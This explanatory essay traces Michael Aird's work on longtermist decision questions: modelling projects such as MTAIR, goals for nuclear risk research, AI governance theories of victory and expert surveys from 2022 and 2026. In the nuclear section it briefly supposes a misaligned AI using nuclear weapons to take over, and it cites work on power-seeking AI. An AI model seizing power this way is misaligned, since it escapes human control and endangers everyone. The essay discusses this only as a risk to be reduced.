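The inputs are also weak. In *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, Dickens calls his answers "extremely preliminary guesses". He based one estimate of institutional failure on the rate at which nations cease to exist, about 0.5% a year. A reader objected that many institutions, such as the Catholic Church, last for centuries only by changing their values wholesale. That suggests the true rate of value drift is higher.

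The largest risk in the table is the 5% chance of value drift for individuals, which donors can take steps to guard against. Aird planned to give 10% of his income to direct work the following year and to invest more than that for later. He thought he might use a donor-advised fund, which commits money to charity before the donor chooses the recipient. This would stop him from later spending the money on himself, but not from giving it to a cause he had once thought less important. He would choose the direct work mainly for its punting-like benefits, such as mentoring new researchers. He admitted that he was giving the 10% partly because he wanted to, and that investing it might be better.

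### From a list to a model

Aird's questions don't determine when to act, because they come without probabilities, weights or a rule for combining the answers. Aird gives the example of Bob, who thinks leverage is falling but might still invest his donation for ten years so that it grows. At 5% a year, he will have 63% more money. If leverage falls by a fifth in that time, he will do about 30% more good by waiting, but if it halves, he will do about 19% less. Bob can learn from the list that leverage and investment growth both matter, but he has to supply the numbers and work out for himself that he should multiply them.

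The maps and models that Aird hoped others would build could fill this gap. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah had already mapped part of the AI branch in 2019. Their *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* diagrams how disagreements about AI risk depend on one another, but doesn't include probabilities.

In the MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risks), a team led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander drew a much larger map in Analytica, a program for building decision models. An arrow from one hypothesis to another means that learning about the first should change one's estimate of the second. For example, whether advanced AI will act as an agent affects whether it will try to improve itself, which affects how suddenly it might become powerful. Unlike a question in Aird's tree, one hypothesis can have arrows to many others.

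The team planned to fill the model with experts' estimates, which users could replace with their own. The program would then run the model many times with randomly drawn values to estimate, for example, the chance of a particular catastrophe or the chance that a safety method would prevent it. In 2021 this part was still mostly a plan, and the team used *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* to ask readers how to collect the estimates. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes an initial software version that can take probabilities. The MTAIR project's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* page still describes the model as preliminary. Editing the full model also requires an expensive licence, which limits how many people can enter their own beliefs.

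Others have since started from smaller arguments. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an Analytica model based on Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI systems might seek power. Carlsmith's argument has only a handful of premises, and it is also the main test case in a thesis on automating MTAIR's approach, which includes the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*. The author wants software to extract the structure and probabilities from written arguments, so that researchers don't have to spend months building each model by hand.

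Rethink Priorities, the research organisation Aird later joined, came closest to what he had asked for with its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model in 2023. Users can change the assumptions and see how much good a dollar does in global health, animal welfare or existential risk reduction. But the model compares causes, including some that Aird's list leaves out because it assumes longtermism, and it doesn't show when a longtermist should give.

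Formal modelling can also reveal a crux that people might not pick out of a list. The AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, has 33 parameters, one of which governs whether the length of the tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that parameter could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A donor who wants to act before then would have to spend almost immediately in the first case, but could invest for two decades in the second. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, considers the model far too sensitive to this parameter and built a simpler one with eight parameters.

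## Aird's work at Rethink Priorities and surveys of expert opinion

Aird joined Rethink Priorities at the end of 2020 and restarted its research on nuclear risk, which had been on hold since early that year. He explains in *Overview of Rethink Priorities’ work on risks from nuclear weapons* (2021) that he hoped to improve decisions about how much to prioritise nuclear risk and what to do about it. His 2020 list had left out the question of what to do about it.

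### What nuclear work is for

Aird found that effective altruists often had one or two reasons for working on nuclear risk and hadn't considered others. In *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk* (2022), posted under his forum name, MichaelA, he distinguishes eight goals and ranks them, with some ties.

| Category | Goal | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist, about nuclear risk | Block direct paths to long-term harm, such as a nuclear winter that kills almost everyone | 1 |
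| | Block indirect paths, such as a war that upsets relations between great powers | 1 |
| Longtermist, with benefits for other causes | Give individuals skills and contacts they can use elsewhere | 2 |
| | Give the movement expertise and credibility | 2 |
| | Produce knowledge that helps with other risks | 3 |
| | Help the movement recruit and keep people | 3 |
| | Correct the movement's own mistakes about nuclear risk | 5 |
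| Near-term | Reduce the harm nuclear weapons do in the near future | 4 |

He drafted the post in about three hours and called the ranking "pretty unstable". The distinctions between the goals are more useful than their ranking, because each goal calls for different work.

Someone worried about direct paths should concentrate on the largest wars, in which many powerful warheads hit densely populated cities. The main crux for them is how likely a nuclear winter is to cause an existential catastrophe. Someone worried about indirect paths might consider ten warheads on cities or 400 on missile silos bad enough, since either might wreck international cooperation, and needs to know whether anyone can make nuclear war in general much less likely.

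Others see nuclear policy work as a way to train people to govern AI, but they should ask whether cybersecurity work would train them better. Two organisations told Aird that benefits for other causes were a major argument for their nuclear work. He worried that effective altruists might overrate such benefits because they were already interested in nuclear risk. That worry is reasonable, since an organisation that chose nuclear policy purely as training would presumably have compared it with the alternatives first.

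Aird also considered a misaligned AI that uses nuclear weapons to take over. Persuading political leaders not to launch would be roughly useless against this, though smaller arsenals might help. Even then, he thought working on the AI might be better.

The approach is recognisably that of the 2020 list, except that Aird no longer assumes longtermism, so the goal itself becomes a crux.

### Research ideas and their reception

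Aird also published eleven ideas for nuclear research in 2022. He rated each for importance, tractability, neglectedness and "outsourceability", which meant how well it would work to pay or persuade people outside effective altruism to do the project. The only two ideas with the top rating for importance were to evaluate intermediate goals for reducing nuclear risk and to study how a nuclear war would affect climate, farming and famine. The famine project scored fairly low on tractability but fairly high on outsourceability, which makes sense because it needs climate modellers.

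Aird had spent about half his time for a year on nuclear risk. In a footnote, he estimated how many people and how much money he would recommend devoting to it if suitable people did another year of full-time research and he read the results. His 90% intervals ran from 2 to 1,000 people in the effective altruism community and from $200,000 to $100 million a year. The top of each range is 500 times the bottom. That is too wide for a funder to plan with, but it's a good argument for doing more research before spending heavily.

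Aird and Will Aldred began work on the first of the two top-rated ideas in Rethink Priorities' *Intermediate goals for reducing risks from nuclear weapons*. They tentatively judged that preventing nuclear war was the least promising of four broad aims for additional resources, partly because the mainstream field already works on it. They preferred limiting how a war plays out, helping society withstand and recover from one, or supporting the whole field. But they only had time to write up prevention properly, so readers can't check the comparison. They also warned that making a nuclear war less harmful could weaken deterrence and so make war more likely.

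In 2022, a fellow at the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, a research programme, compiled a separate list of cruxes about nuclear risk. The fellow reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that most people in the field should try to reduce the chance of any nuclear war. The fellow found Aird's write-ups very helpful for generating ideas but thought they engaged too little with the academic literature and the mainstream debate.

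The criticism is fair. Scholars have argued about deterrence since the 1940s, and whether it's wise to limit the damage from a war depends heavily on how deterrence works. Aird admitted that he was far from an expert. In Aird's defence, the fellow couldn't find a good overview of the mainstream debate either. The fellow's own view came from a few weeks of dedicated reading and discussion on top of earlier study, so neither ranking deserves much confidence.

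Aird's nuclear work influenced at least one research programme. According to ERA's *Nuclear Risk*, the ERA fellowship's agenda "draws substantially" on Rethink Priorities' work and ties in strongly with Aird's research ideas. The agenda's categories are almost the same as those in his 2021 overview: modelling wars between particular countries, exploring uncertainties common to many wars, and evaluating interventions. This is evidence that people used the nuclear research, but not that they used the 2020 list.

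### From theories of victory to actions

Aird left nuclear research because Rethink Priorities was offered a large grant to build an AI governance team, which he then helped manage. By 2023 the team had about eight people. In a podcast interview that year, Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, he said that people working on AI risk had a portfolio of candidate plans but hadn't agreed on a single one.

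He calls each candidate a theory of victory, meaning a main, high-level plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI with lasting good outcomes. He described five:

- Countries create an international regime that monitors AI development and stops unsafe projects, as treaties and inspectors have done to some extent for nuclear weapons.
- The United States and its allies do much the same through export controls and other kinds of pressure.
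- The leading companies coordinate on safety, and their best practices become industry standards and then law.
- One company builds an aligned AI that is just capable enough to end the most dangerous period, perhaps by helping to set up a treaty or by doing alignment research.
- Humanity muddles through with many imperfect safeguards that fail in different ways.

An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce AI risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Aird wants people to weight each theory of victory, work out which intermediate goals would help or harm it, and only then choose actions. The weight shouldn't simply be the theory's chance of success, because a plan that will probably succeed anyway needs less help.

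If $w_t$ is the weight on theory $t$ and $v_{g,t}$ is how much goal $g$ helps that theory, the value of the goal is

$$V_g = \sum_t w_t \, v_{g,t}$$

In the interview, Aird used weights of 20% for the American-led plan and 15% for the international one, only as an illustration. He thought American export controls on AI chips probably help the American-led plan but may damage the international one by raising tension with China. Suppose the effects are +3 and −3 on some scale. The controls are then worth 0.15 overall, but someone who swaps the two weights will get −0.15 and oppose them. Now suppose better technology for tracking chips is worth +2 to both plans, since each depends on knowing where the chips are. It's worth 0.7 under either set of weights, so people who disagree about which plan is better can still fund it together.

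People might instead disagree about the effects of export controls. Aird pointed out that the controls could help an international agreement by giving the United States more leverage, in which case the −3 is wrong. Writing out the weights and effects separately makes it easier to tell whether people disagree about the weights or the effects.

An intermediate goal can also affect several theories at once, which the 2020 tree didn't allow for. Aird didn't expect anyone to fill in all the numbers. He offered the scheme mainly as a way to think, unlike people who build formal models.

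He thought a treaty was less likely to succeed than coordination among companies. But treaties take years to set up, while companies can change their practices quickly in an emergency, so he thought some people should start on a treaty now and be ready to drop it if the prospects get worse.

### The survey of 2022

In October and November 2022, Aird and Max Räuker sent a survey to 229 people they had reason to believe knew about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. They describe the survey in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023). Open Philanthropy commissioned the work. Respondents gave their theories of victory, their estimates of AI risk and timelines, and their reactions to funding for 53 intermediate goals. Aird and Räuker set conditions on sharing the full results, but Aird discussed some of the main findings in the interview.

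Respondents imagined Open Philanthropy spending $5 million a year on a goal for at least five years, and rated how they would feel about it from −3 to 3. Among their favourites were:

- better security and monitoring of very large computing clusters around the world
- wider belief within leading AI companies in democracies that advanced AI is very dangerous
- more American or British government spending on security features in AI chips
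- better coordination between the leading companies
- lower odds of a war between great powers

Respondents disliked the idea of more government spending on general AI research. A high rating for a goal doesn't mean that just anyone should pursue it, because respondents probably assumed that Open Philanthropy would spend the money carefully.

Ratings for a goal typically had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, which Aird took as a fair amount of consensus. But with that spread, if a goal averages +1 and the ratings follow a bell curve, about a fifth of respondents will rate it below zero, opposing it. Respondents also rated how likely further research or debate was to change their answers, and these ratings averaged near the middle of the scale.

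Aird and Räuker didn't ask how much each goal would help under each theory of victory, so they collected the formula's $V_g$ but not its $v_{g,t}$. Two respondents could both give chip security a 2, one because it would help enforce a treaty and the other because it would strengthen the United States. They would disagree once somebody had to choose between designs that the whole world could inspect and designs that only Washington controlled.

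The results also soon became dated. Aird pointed out that the survey came before ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to longtermist causes. He expected a repeat in 2023 to show more enthusiasm for raising awareness of AI risk in companies and governments. American export controls on chips were in the news when most people replied, which might have inflated the ratings for work on computing hardware. Aird doubted this, because people at a strategy conference the month before the controls had been just as keen on such work.

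### Max Daniel's case against surveys

In 2020, Aird had suggested surveys as one of the next steps, to collect people's beliefs about the crucial questions. When a reader endorsed the idea in the comments on the list, Max Daniel replied that he used to think similarly but had become sceptical. He had run internal surveys on such questions at what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and never published the results.

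He had found it very hard to decide what to ask, including how to define different types of AI risk. People interpreted the definitions differently and usually disagreed a lot. Worst of all, he suspected that many had no stable view and more or less made up a number when he asked for one. He wouldn't have felt comfortable letting the results directly influence his own goals or an organisation's.

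Aird thought these disappointing findings were worth knowing, because outsiders might assume that researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute broadly agreed about AI risk, or that defining its types was easy. Daniel accepted this but found the message hard to get right. He wanted people to learn that the field needs independent thinkers, not that nobody in it knows anything. He compared researchers to carpenters, who might answer strange questions about tables badly and still be great at building them.

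They also discussed what a better estimate would change. Daniel thought it made no practical difference whether the risk of extinction from AI this century was 8% or 10%. He thought research that convinced most people the risk was 0.1% would be extremely valuable if that figure were right, but he didn't believe any such project existed. He saw value in the estimates of someone like Toby Ord, who had spent a long time deriving them, but little or none in numbers from people who hadn't done that work.

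Aird replied that many people don't know that experts consider AI far more dangerous than asteroids, and that they would learn this from even rough estimates. Daniel hadn't thought of this use and agreed with it. By the end, both accepted that estimates could inform outsiders and reveal disagreements, and that further work was unlikely to change experts' own estimates much. Daniel also softened his opening comment to allow for surveys with a few carefully chosen questions and a carefully chosen audience.

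The 2022 survey partly addresses his objections. Aird said that respondents each spent several hours on it, so they probably made up fewer answers, and the question about changing their minds let them admit to a weak opinion. Definitions remained a problem, and Aird acknowledged that vague goals sometimes left respondents unsure.

### The survey of 2026

A newer survey is a good test of both positions. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees about risk, timelines and funding. They published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2033.

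Daniel's worry about definitions was justified. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment fairly likely, and not necessarily bad. Another counted only futures that preserve few or none of our values. Two people could both answer 25% with different futures in mind, and the median combines their answers as if they meant the same thing. The organisers had also defined AGI as able to automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones. Some respondents said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone.

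The answers about funding support Aird's case better. Respondents said whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 to 2. Work against misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14, close to neutral, but views differed with respondents' AGI timelines. Those whose 50% date for AGI was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer.

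This looks like a crux. A donor who expects AGI in 2040 may think that researchers have time to solve alignment and that extra money would do more elsewhere, but might well change their mind if they came to expect it in 2030. The survey doesn't prove that it is one, because beliefs about how hard alignment is could affect both answers. Still, it gives the two sides something specific to argue about, and Daniel himself had said that surveys could identify specific disagreements.

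A reader suggested that the score may be low because some respondents imagined a growing budget and asked for more of nearly everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and had to cut something. If so, −0.14 is an average of answers to two different questions. That wouldn't obviously explain the split by timelines, unless people with longer timelines were also more likely to assume a fixed budget.

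The same reader objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of views, then presented their answers as the opinion of leaders in AI safety. The reader also said that the recommended reading included memos promoting work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power. That cause got the strongest support in the survey, with 43 of the 59 wanting more resources for it.

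One of the organisers accepted that the invitations favoured people with certain views, but thought the memos had less effect than the reader implied. Soon after launch, attendees' votes decided which memos were most prominent, and many attendees had probably answered before reading them or had thought about the issue long before. The organiser didn't have full data on this. Comparing early and late answers would help, though early respondents may differ in other ways.

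The effect of selection on timelines is easier to see. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, the middle half of answers for when full automation would have a 50% chance of being feasible ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. At the summit, the corresponding range for AGI was 2031 to 2036. The definitions differ and AI improved a lot between the surveys, but much of the gap is probably due to who answered. People who think AGI is far away seldom choose careers in preventing AI catastrophes. The summit figures are therefore good evidence of what this community believes, but much weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive.

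### From research to grantmaking

Aird taught school maths until early 2020, months before he published the list. After his work at Rethink Priorities, he co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and co-directed it until November 2023, according to IAPS's *Michael Aird*. He then worked at the RAND research institute and became an associate director of its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. Longview Philanthropy's *Michael Aird* says he joined the centre's predecessor in its early months and helped it grow to over 100 people.

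Aird now leads AI grantmaking as AI Program Director at Longview, which advises donors and makes grants. Longview directed over $50 million in 2025 across all its causes. Its AI team supported American policy advocacy, research on digital sentience, and mechanisms built into AI hardware. Digital sentience was on Aird's 2020 list, and chip security did well in the 2022 survey. Many people in the field care about both topics, so the overlap isn't evidence that either document influenced the grants.
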